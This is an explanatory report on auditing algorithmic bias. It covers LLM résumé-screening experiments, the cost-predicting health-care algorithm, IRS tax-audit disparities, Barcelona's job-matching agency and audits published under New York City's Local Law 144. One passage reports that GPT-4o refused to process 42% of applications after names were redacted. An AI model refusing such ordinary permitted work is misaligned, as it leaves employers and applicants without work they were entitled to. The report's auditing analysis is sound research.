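Researchers can also plant differences in qualifications to check whether a model is evaluating applicants at all. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) audited eight AI platforms and found that several that appeared relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. Castleman and colleagues added or removed up to three qualifications that a job advertisement had asked for. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better applicant 96% of the time on average. On résumés adapted from those of real software engineers, Llama 3.3 70B correctly declined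 to choose in 98% of equal pairs, which would look excellent in a bias audit, but it also declined in 57% of pairs where one applicant was better.

Paired tests can also use text that has a known right answer. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, wrote sentences such as one in which a country's funding claims collapse when partners ask for proof. A model should judge that country "not credible" whether the name is Sweden or Algeria. Across 16 models, changing only the name shifted answers in favour of Western and wealthier countries. Because the right answer is known, a gap between countries also shows that the model is making errors, unlike a gap between paired résumés that have no known right answer.

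### Résumés without names

In the Japanese experiment, Hoffstedde and colleagues first told the models to ignore names and gender, which barely reduced women's advantage. They then used a program to delete the names, and the advantage almost disappeared. But the deletion also led GPT-4o to refuse to process 42% of the redacted applications.

The résumés in that experiment contained few signs of gender besides the names, because the researchers had attached male and female names to the same text, but real résumés contain more. For example, Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learnt to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and deleting applicants' names would not have prevented this.

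Chen and Xiao measured how much information about ethnicity remains in a résumé without a name. They wrote 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney and varied only a closing section on community work, activities and interests. Every version listed English as the applicant's only language. When the section contained obvious clues, all nine models identified the intended background every time. With subtle clues, they did so 9% to 69% of the time, depending on the model.

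A model that can infer someone's background doesn't necessarily use it. When the same models scored applicants from 0 to 100, Chen and Xiao estimated that any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points. The yes-or-no decisions were less informative because most of the models shortlisted everyone. An employer with many more applicants than interviews would need to repeat the test with a realistic limit on how many applicants the model can select.

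### Searching for unexpected biases

An auditor who varies only names will miss bias based on other traits. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for such traits. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes traits that might affect decisions. For each trait, a model writes two versions of every application, one that emphasises the trait and one that removes or reduces it. The researchers submit both versions to the model under test and check whether one version gets a favourable decision significantly more often. With the help of another model, they also read the tested model's written reasoning and drop any trait that it cites as a reason in more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

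They applied this method to seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. They found the familiar preferences for women and minorities, mostly with gaps of 2 to 6 percentage points, and some less expected ones. One model favoured Spanish-speaking job applicants by 4 points, although the job description didn't mention languages. Two models favoured formally written loan applications, by 3 and 4 points. A preference for formal English could disadvantage people with less education or a different first language, but auditors are unlikely to record writing style as a protected attribute.

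The search covers only traits that the first model proposes. Rewriting an application can also change more than the intended trait, and the researchers' quality check removed 42% of the candidates for this reason. About a third of the reported biases had confidence intervals that included zero. The method also deliberately leaves out biases that a model states openly. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, often mentioned applicants' demographics in its reasoning, so many of its possible biases did not appear in the results. An audit of unequal outcomes would need to include these biases, since stating the reason for a rejection does not make the applicant better off.

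Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked for bias in everyday situations rather than in applications. They had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, genders and political views and choose between two reasonable actions, for example when caring for a feverish child. They collected 506 situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly. In one, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one.

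This collection does not show how common such biases are, because Alexander and colleagues discarded situations without a clear difference and could replace each one up to three times. If every attempt had a 5% risk of a false alarm, chance could have produced about 150 of the 506 cases (804 × (1 − 0.95⁴)), so it can't account for most of them. Two other models also showed broadly the same patterns when they played the same characters.

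The researchers then asked 500 members of the public which of two cases more deserved investigation. Participants prioritised high-stakes situations and cases where a whole group made the same choice. The size of the gap mattered only for political views. Individuals agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more than chance, though their combined choices distinguished some cases. Some dismissed a difference because it matched a stereotype they believed. One participant objected that the model made women seem frightened of a stranger at the door, while another thought the same behaviour fitted women well. Crowds can therefore flag cases that experts might overlook, but a low ranking is poor evidence that a case is harmless.

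### Whether people follow biased recommendations

Employers often say that a person makes the final hiring decision. Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested how much protection this offers in an experiment with 528 people, who screened résumés using simulated AI systems whose recommendations favored candidates of certain races. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports that participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate.

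Human review would remove very little of a disparity if reviewers accepted 90% of the software's recommendations. Suppose the software chooses between equally qualified black and white applicants and recommends the white one 60% of the time. If reviewers choose evenly in the remaining 10% of cases, white applicants will still get 59% of the interviews. An employer could find out whether its own reviewers do better by having some of them judge the same applications without seeing the recommendations.

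## Outcome records of systems in use

An organisation that already uses an AI system has records of what happened to real people, and an auditor can compare those records across groups. In the experiments on language models, by contrast, researchers invented the applicants and decided how many could succeed. For the hypothetical hiring tool, the records would include applicants' actual career breaks, the cutoff the company applied and every case in which a recruiter overruled the score. They could therefore reveal disparities that changing applicants' names would not.

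Outcome records leave the cause of a gap uncertain. Unlike the two copies in a paired-input test, the women and men in a company's files differ in experience, in the jobs they apply for and in much that nobody recorded. How well an auditor can explain a gap depends on what else the records contain.

### A health care algorithm that predicted costs

The best-known study of this kind is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The study examined one widely used commercial tool, using its scores for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital, along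 with the patients' insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results.

The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. In effect, black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

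The cause was the target label, because the developer had trained the tool to predict a patient's health care costs and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of black patients.

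An auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have passed the tool.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average annual cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The scores were roughly calibrated for costs, so the first two rows show almost no disparity. A paired-input test would also have found no disparity, because the tool didn't use race and would have given two patients with identical insurance claims the same score.

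Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted, to see how much the target mattered. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
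| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of black patients among those the model selected, but it identified fewer of the most expensive patients. A hospital that ran the programme only to save money could defend predicting cost. The disparity counts as an error only if the programme is meant for the sickest people, which is how hospitals described it.

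In a simulation from the study, removing the bias raised the black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. It relied on known illnesses, which a model would have to predict, so the 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

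The records also showed that, after doctors reviewed the scores, Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised it to 26.9%. Human review therefore corrected little of the disparity, although doctors had more information than the tool used.

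The count of illnesses includes only diagnosed ones, so it misses more illness in people who see doctors less often. If black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true disparity was larger than the measured one. The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new prediction target that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This test used past records, so it doesn't show how many patients later received better care.

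### Whom the US tax agency audits

A similar problem arose at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), where an audit means a check of someone's tax return. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 tax audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers inferred it from first names, surnames and neighbourhoods.

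The researchers calculated the disparity in two ways. One method weights each return by the probability that the taxpayer is black, and the other measures how steeply the audit rate rises with that probability. To check both methods, they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. The check indicated that the first method understates the disparity and the second overstates it, so the true figure should lie between the two estimates.

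On this basis, the IRS audited black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The gap was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, when the agency audited about 0.5% of all returns. These estimates assume that the pattern in North Carolina holds nationally, which data from six other states support. Without such an assumption, the wider bounds that Kallus, Mao and Zhou derived would not even show which group was audited more.

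About 70% of the disparity came from unequal audit rates among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers that depends on their earnings and number of children. Other ways of dividing up the disparity put this share between 32% and 83%. Only about a fifth of the disparity arose because black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit and the IRS audits claimants unusually often.

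These unequal rates might be justified if black claimants had underreported more tax. Ordinary audits can't show whether they did, because these audits reveal errors only among people the IRS chose to check. But the IRS also audits a random sample of taxpayers every year, and Elzayn and colleagues pooled almost 72,000 of these cases. Among claimants who had underreported similar amounts, the IRS was still more likely to audit black claimants.

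The random sample also let the researchers simulate other selection rules. Each rule in the table selects 1.45% of claimants for audit, the same share the IRS audited. The figures come from the method that understates the disparity.

| Whom the IRS audits | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual choices | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Those who underreported the most tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |
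| Those predicted to have underreported the most tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Those who overclaimed the most in credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Those predicted to have overclaimed the most in credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

Changing the target from credits to total tax reverses the disparity, because the two targets select different errors. Large overclaims of credits usually involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. About 27% of black claimants and 16% of others made this error. Elzayn and colleagues think the eligibility rules contribute, since an adult generally can't claim an unmarried partner's child even when helping to support that child. The largest sums of unpaid tax come from people who hide so much business income that they seem poor enough for the credit, and few of them are black.

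According to public documents, the main IRS selection program looks for wrongly claimed credits. The agency keeps the details confidential, but the last row of the table comes close to its actual choices, which supports this explanation. The target was probably not the only cause, because the gap would have been 1.1 percentage points with perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed credits, compared with 1.75 points when a model had to predict who had. Elzayn and colleagues found that birth records more often lacked the father's details for children claimed by black taxpayers, which makes a valid claim harder to confirm.

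If the IRS switched targets, the share of its audits that involve claimants with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. Each of these audits costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The extra tax found would exceed the extra cost, but with its current staff the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

Past results can also mislead an agency about whom to select. The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, found that the IRS counts a tax audit as having changed the return when the taxpayer doesn't reply. IRS research suggests that black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Since the agency uses past results to plan new tax audits, it may learn to select people who don't answer letters instead of people who broke the rules.

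In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, the IRS (2023) accepted the study's general findings, which its own research had confirmed. The Treasury's inspector general for tax later reviewed the agency's changes in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (TIGTA, 2025). The responsible division started 86,521 audits of credit claims in fiscal year 2024, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. The IRS had also introduced a new scoring model and developed two others to test, but it had no results yet and had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity.

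The goal matters because fewer tax audits can shrink the gap between two groups' audit rates without changing the ratio. If the IRS halved the rates in the first row of the table, the gap would fall from about 2 percentage points to 1, but the IRS would still audit black claimants 2.9 times as often as others.

### Barcelona's employment agency

An audit from August 2026 covers the system that Barcelona Activa, the city's development agency, uses to find candidates for local employers. People make most of the decisions in it. For each vacancy, an analyst chooses keywords and filters, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, reviews the profiles it returns and sends the employer a shortlist. The filters include sex and age, and the agency keeps no record of which filters the analyst used.

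In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But shortlisting rates for women and men differed more for some kinds of job.

| Entries compared | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
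|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Women's share of candidates also fell between matching and shortlisting in some male-dominated fields. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27% of the candidates matched to vacancies but under 15% of those shortlisted. In health care, where women were already the majority, their share rose.

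Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit under New York City's hiring law would have missed all this, because it would have compared women's shares of registered and hired candidates. But the *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* instead requires an auditor to calculate selection rates and impact ratios where a tool selects candidates to move forward. This applies to tools used for screening as well as for the final decision, according to JD Supra's summary of the final rules. If the law covered Barcelona's process, an auditor would naturally compare shortlisting rates.

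That could have produced a different result. The shares of registered and hired candidates imply an impact ratio of about 0.93. But in 2017 the agency shortlisted about 18% of candidates, with a gap of 6.5 percentage points between men and women, which implies a ratio of roughly 0.7, below the four-fifths threshold. The criticism is still partly right. DCWP (2023), the city department responsible for the rules, lists sex and race or ethnicity as the categories for the calculation. An auditor who did only the required calculations would not have separated full-time from part-time jobs, or older women from younger ones.

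The Barcelona data contain nothing on candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, so the audit can't show whether equally suitable women and men had the same chance. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences can't explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts do the matching. But analysts may have considered what candidates said they wanted.

Gender is missing from 24% of records, but this alone probably doesn't explain the result for mid-salary jobs. If these records were spread evenly and half belonged to women, the gap would close only if the agency had shortlisted those women about 6 percentage points more often than those men. That would be a large difference when fewer than one in ten candidates make the shortlist.

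Some of the published figures are inconsistent, which is more worrying. If 24% of 497,000 entries lack gender, about 378,000 remain, yet the paper reports more than 240,000 each for women and men. The shortlisting rate for all men is 11.9%, but it is below 9.5% in every salary band, so the salary analysis must leave out many entries or use different ones. The paper also reports that candidates aged 16 to 25 had the highest discard rate of any age group, at about 13%, although the rates for all men and all women were over 35%. Readers can't tell which entries each ratio covers.

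Galdón-Clavell also tested many subdivisions of the data, including 20 sectors, three salary bands, two contract types and several groups by age, education and origin. Some of these would show a gap by chance. The ratios of 0.786 and 0.758 had p-values below 0.001, which would remain significant after a correction for about 50 tests. But those p-values were calculated as if every entry were independent, and they understate the uncertainty because one person can appear in many entries and candidates compete for places on the same shortlist.

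The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both rates would have reduced the gap only to about 3 points, so women's chances relative to men's also improved. The impact ratio rose from roughly 0.7 to 0.87, but the records don't show why. Because the table above pools all five years, the disparities it shows in mid-salary and full-time jobs might have come mostly from the early years and largely disappeared by the end.

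The paper recommends continuous monitoring with help from outside evaluators, and Galdón-Clavell's company, Eticas, sells audits. This possible conflict of interest is a reason for someone else to reanalyse the data, although the inconsistent figures would justify a reanalysis on their own.

Two of the findings don't depend on the disputed ratios. The data contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Either older people never reached the system or someone removed them from the data. An auditor who calculated only impact ratios would have missed this, since a group with no entries has no selection rate. The agency also couldn't find out how TalentClue matched or ranked candidates, so nobody could separate the platform's effect from that of the analysts.

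### A child-welfare model and a hospital alarm

Eticas had earlier audited a model that a Latin American government used to find children at risk. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. In July 2026, Galdon Clavell and Magaard described the findings in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* without naming the country, so outsiders can't check them.

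The model scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables from sources such as school and criminal records. Every month, local offices received a list of children to prioritise, with alerts for the 5% at highest estimated risk. The model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family, but officials described the score as the child's risk of having their rights violated. The developers had tried five possible targets and chosen this one because the model could predict it best. Many abused children never enter such a programme, because it has no room or because the agency never hears of them.

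The developers' headline figure was a score of 0.94 for how well the model ranked children by risk, where 1 is perfect. But at the cutoff for alerts, the model flagged only 73% of the children who were later separated. About three in 1,000 children were separated. At these rates, the model would flag 5,000 of every 100,000 children, including 219 of the 300 later separated. More than 95% of alerts would concern children who stayed with their families, though some of those children may have needed help.

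Children who were citizens received high-risk scores 1.62 times as often as foreign children. That looks like a disparity against citizens if an alert leads to an unwelcome investigation, and against foreigners if it brings help. Many migrant children had no national identification number, so they were probably underrepresented in the data. The model flagged Indigenous children more often than others, although the developers had deliberately left out indigenous status. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children whose records had no information on their parents, even though the developers had excluded both groups from training and testing.

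The same firm's audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating, did become public. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that among patients aged 18 to 39 whom the system flagged, 68% of the men and 39% of the women died in hospital. The system also missed a disproportionate share of deaths among women of that age. The sample of 2,874 records from one hospital was small for such comparisons. An alarm that leads staff to save a patient looks like a false alarm in the records, so if staff responded better to alarms about young women, the system would appear less accurate for them. Obermeyer and colleagues checked their data for a similar effect and ruled out a large one.

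### What made the disparities visible

In both US studies, the researchers could measure what the system was meant to find separately from what it predicted. Obermeyer and colleagues had diagnoses and blood tests, while Elzayn and colleagues had random audits that covered all of a person's tax. The auditors of the child-welfare model had no such measure. They could explain why separation from the family was a poor measure of harm, but they could not count the harmed children whom the model missed.

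The disparities also appeared at the points where an organisation made its decisions. Averages over all patients would not have shown who qualified at the 97th percentile, and the ranking score of 0.94 did not show which children the alerts missed. In Barcelona, comparing registered candidates with hired ones did not reveal the differences at the shortlisting stage.

Removing protected attributes did not prevent any of these disparities. The health care tool did not use race, the IRS did not know taxpayers' race, and the child-welfare model did not use indigenous status. An auditor who inspected only the list of inputs would have missed the disparities.

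All of these auditors also needed an insider's cooperation. A hospital supplied the patient records, IRS and Treasury employees co-wrote the tax study, and an international funder arranged access to the child-welfare data. These cases can't show how common such disparities are, because organisations that open their files may differ from those that refuse, and audits that find nothing may attract less attention.

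## Published audits under New York City's hiring law

Researchers usually have nothing to examine when an organisation refuses to open its records. New York City tried to solve this problem for hiring by requiring employers to publish bias audits. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023.

### What employers must publish

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* lets employers and employment agencies use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has audited the tool within the past year. The law applies to jobs based at least part-time at an office in the city, remote jobs attached to such an office, and employment agencies located there.

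If the tool selects applicants, the auditor must calculate each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. The auditor makes these calculations for the two sexes, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity.

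The employer must post the audit results on its website, along with the source of the data, the number of applicants whose group is unknown and the date it began using the tool. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool on them. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. The city's rules include an invented example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In that example, ten of the 14 groups defined by both sex and race or ethnicity have an impact ratio below 0.8, and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer with these results would satisfy the law by publishing them and could, under this law, keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different city agency handles those complaints.

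For the invented warehouse tool, the company would have to publish the ratio of 0.70 for women, but it would not have to publish anything about age or the suitable applicants the tool missed.

### Why so few audits are public

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as if looking for a job, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The team found audits from only 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. Most employers in the sample had hired graduates of one university, so the study provides little evidence about, for example, warehouse work.

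These figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law, because many may not have needed an audit. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose two companies buy the same résumé screener. One gives the screener's score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and a recruiter's rating and a skills test 30% each. The other gives the score and the recruiter's rating 40% each, and the test 20%. Only the first company needs an audit, although both may reject the same people.

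Each employer decides whether the law applies to it, and outsiders cannot check. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance." A missing audit could mean that the employer uses no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt, is still looking for an auditor, or is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The law also exempts searches for people who have not applied for a specific job, so it might not cover a system like Barcelona's, in which analysts search a database of registered candidates.

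A longer search found more audits but had similar results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a posted audit.

Some employers probably withhold bad results. For a companion study, *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people involved in these audits. According to Wright and colleagues, several audit firms said in those interviews that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A client's lawyers might well advise this, because the fine for using a tool without a published audit is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff win a much more expensive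 discrimination case.

Selective publication can make hiring tools as a whole look better than they are. If 50 of 100 audited tools had an impact ratio below 0.8, and employers published only 10% of those audits but 80% of the rest, the public would see five audits with a ratio below 0.8 and 40 with a ratio of 0.8 or higher.

### How often ratios fall below 0.8

The two studies of published audits seem to disagree. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in 13 different reports and found only nine below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. They also put the share above 0.8 at 96%, which doesn't quite match that count. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

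The first figure is a share of ratios and the second a share of audits. A full audit contains 23 ratios, and three of them are 1.00 by definition, because they belong to the most selected group in each comparison. If each of the other 20 had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the rest, the share of audits with at least one low ratio would be

**1 − 0.96²⁰ = 56%**

With a 2% chance, it would be 33%. Ratios within an audit are not independent, and the studies examined different sets of audits, so the calculation shows only that both findings could be true.

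In the larger study, every ratio below 0.8 came from a comparison by race or by race and sex together, not from comparing all women with all men. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate. Gerchick and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the rest.

Chance probably explains some of the low ratios. In another invented example from the city's rules, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Each group is also compared with the most selected group, which may be a small group whose high rate is due to chance. Even if a scoring tool treats everyone alike, there is a 31% chance that at least three members of a group of four will score above the median. That group's scoring rate would be at least 75%, and a group with a rate of 50% would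 then have a ratio of 0.67 or less.

The rules let auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, although they must still report the group's size and rate. This prevents some false alarms, but it also repeatedly leaves out the ratios for the same groups. In the 13 reports that Wright and colleagues examined, 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

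Auditors have also applied the formula inconsistently. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the comparison group is the one with the highest selection rate, yet 54% of the audits had a ratio above 1. Most of these were by DCI Consulting Group, whose method of combining data sometimes made another group the comparison group. Two other tools flagged suspected cheating, so a high "selection rate" was unfavorable to applicants. Gerchick and colleagues excluded those tools from their analysis of ratios.

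### Applicants whose group is unknown

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than it was recorded for. Auditors must report how many applicants have missing data but leave them out of the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. Let *s* be the number of people from a group whom the tool is known to have selected, *n* the number known to have applied, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all *x* belong to this group, its selection rate lies between two bounds:

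**s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)**

The lower bound applies if the tool rejected all the applicants whose group is unknown, and the upper bound applies if it selected all of them. For example, a group might have 100 known applicants, of whom the tool selected 40, with another 50 applicants whose group is unknown. The calculation holds the selection rate of the most selected group fixed at 50%.

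| What the auditor assumes about the 50 unknown applicants | Group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out, as the law allows | 40% | 0.80 |
| All 50 belong to the group | 27% to 60% | 0.53 to 1.20 |
| Ten belong to the group | 36% to 45% | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| Any number may belong, but the tool is known to have selected 20 of the 50 | 31% to 50% | 0.62 to 1.00 |

A ratio of 1.20 means that the group would have a higher selection rate than the group that had seemed to have the highest. The third row applies if the group makes up a fifth of the applicants whose demographic category is known and a fifth of those whose category is unknown.

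Gerchick and colleagues applied two assumptions to the published audits that disclosed how many people had missing race or sex data. When they assigned all of these people to the group whose impact ratio was being calculated, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assigned them in proportion to the known applicants, 28% could have been. Neither percentage estimates how many ratios really are below 0.8. The researchers doubt that all the people with missing data would come from one group, but also that people who don't state their race or sex resemble those who do.

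The last row of the table suggests that readers could calculate narrower bounds if auditors published the selection rate for people of unknown group, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. This would take little extra work, because an employer knows what its tool did with every applicant, even those whose race it doesn't know.

The city forbids auditors from inferring race or sex. This avoids errors from guessing race by surname and address, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that such inference continues. One described a client that had no data on sex and assumed half its applicants were women because half the US population is. An audit based on that assumption could not measure a disparity between women and men.

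### Data from somewhere else

An employer without enough records of its own can use an audit based on test data. The city's guidance sets no standard for such data, though the employer must explain where the data came from. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used records of real applicants, and the source was unclear in the rest.

Some of the test data were useless. One auditor generated applicants' scores with Python's random number function. Random scores favour no group on average, whatever the hiring tool would have done. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

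Real records can also mislead, because several employers may pool theirs, even if they hire for different kinds of job. For example, two employers might each screen 100 men and 100 women with the same tool. If the first invites 50 men and 30 women, and the second invites 30 men and 50 women, each has an impact ratio of 0.6. In their pooled data, 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women were invited, so both employers could post a ratio of 1.0.

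Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audits posted by different employers, and suspect that some matched because the audits pooled data from several employers. Readers often could not tell how much of the data in an employer's audit came from its own applicants.

Using the median as the cutoff is also a problem for tools that give scores, because few employers interview everyone in the top half. The next table describes 1,000 invented applicants.

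| | Men (600) | Women (400) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 305 (51%) | 195 (49%) | 0.96 |
| Scored in the top 100 | 80 (13%) | 20 (5%) | 0.38 |

A company that interviewed only the top 100 could comply with the law by publishing the ratio of 0.96. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores and say which cutoffs employers use.

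### What auditors can see, and who pays them

Most employers rent their hiring tools from vendors, who often hold the data, but the law places duties only on employers and employment agencies. In interviews by Groves and colleagues, auditors described vendors as a major obstacle. Some vendors worried about trade secrets, and confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers also blocked access to data. One auditor had to be "aggressive" to obtain the records.

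An auditor who gets the data has wide freedom in choosing which to use. The city asks for an explanation if the data cover only certain periods or regions, but does not forbid such limits. One interviewee said it would be easy to pick rows that gave "stellar results", but added that their firm would never do so. Readers of the published summary would have trouble detecting such selection.

The rules disqualify an auditor who helped to develop or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. Auditors do not need a licence, and the DCWP, the city agency that enforces the law, keeps no list of approved auditors. Some employers did early audits in-house, which the rules do not allow, and argued that a separate department was independent enough.

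Interviewees disagreed about how close auditors should be to their clients. Many had audited companies they already worked with. Some also sold advice on preparing for audits or reducing disparities, and two said such work paid better than the audit. One argued that helping clients organise their data had made a better audit possible. Others thought an auditor should only assess, and two pointed out that US law forbids financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

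An auditor who never talks to the client may misunderstand the data, but one who hopes to sell the client more services has a reason to be lenient. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients may have been reluctant to publish failures.

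The interviews are good evidence that these problems occurred, but not of how common they were. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, some auditors with published audits declined, and all the interviews took place in the second half of 2023, when the law was new.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office checks the work of public bodies, published a review of the DCWP's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the DCWP had found one problem in the audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

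The 17 are possible violations that nobody had fully investigated. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where the employers had posted the results. Both write for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits. They explain that the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits. The comparison therefore shows that the city's checks were weak, but it does not cover employers that had published no audit.

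The DCWP relied mostly on complaints and received very few, but the low number was poor evidence of compliance. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if they don't know that software has screened them.

The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that didn't rely on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

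The agency has since become more assertive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note from November, describes a larger budget, a new data analysis division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. Most of the agency's priorities in the note concern consumers, such as hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, but they also include algorithmic decision-making. The note advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

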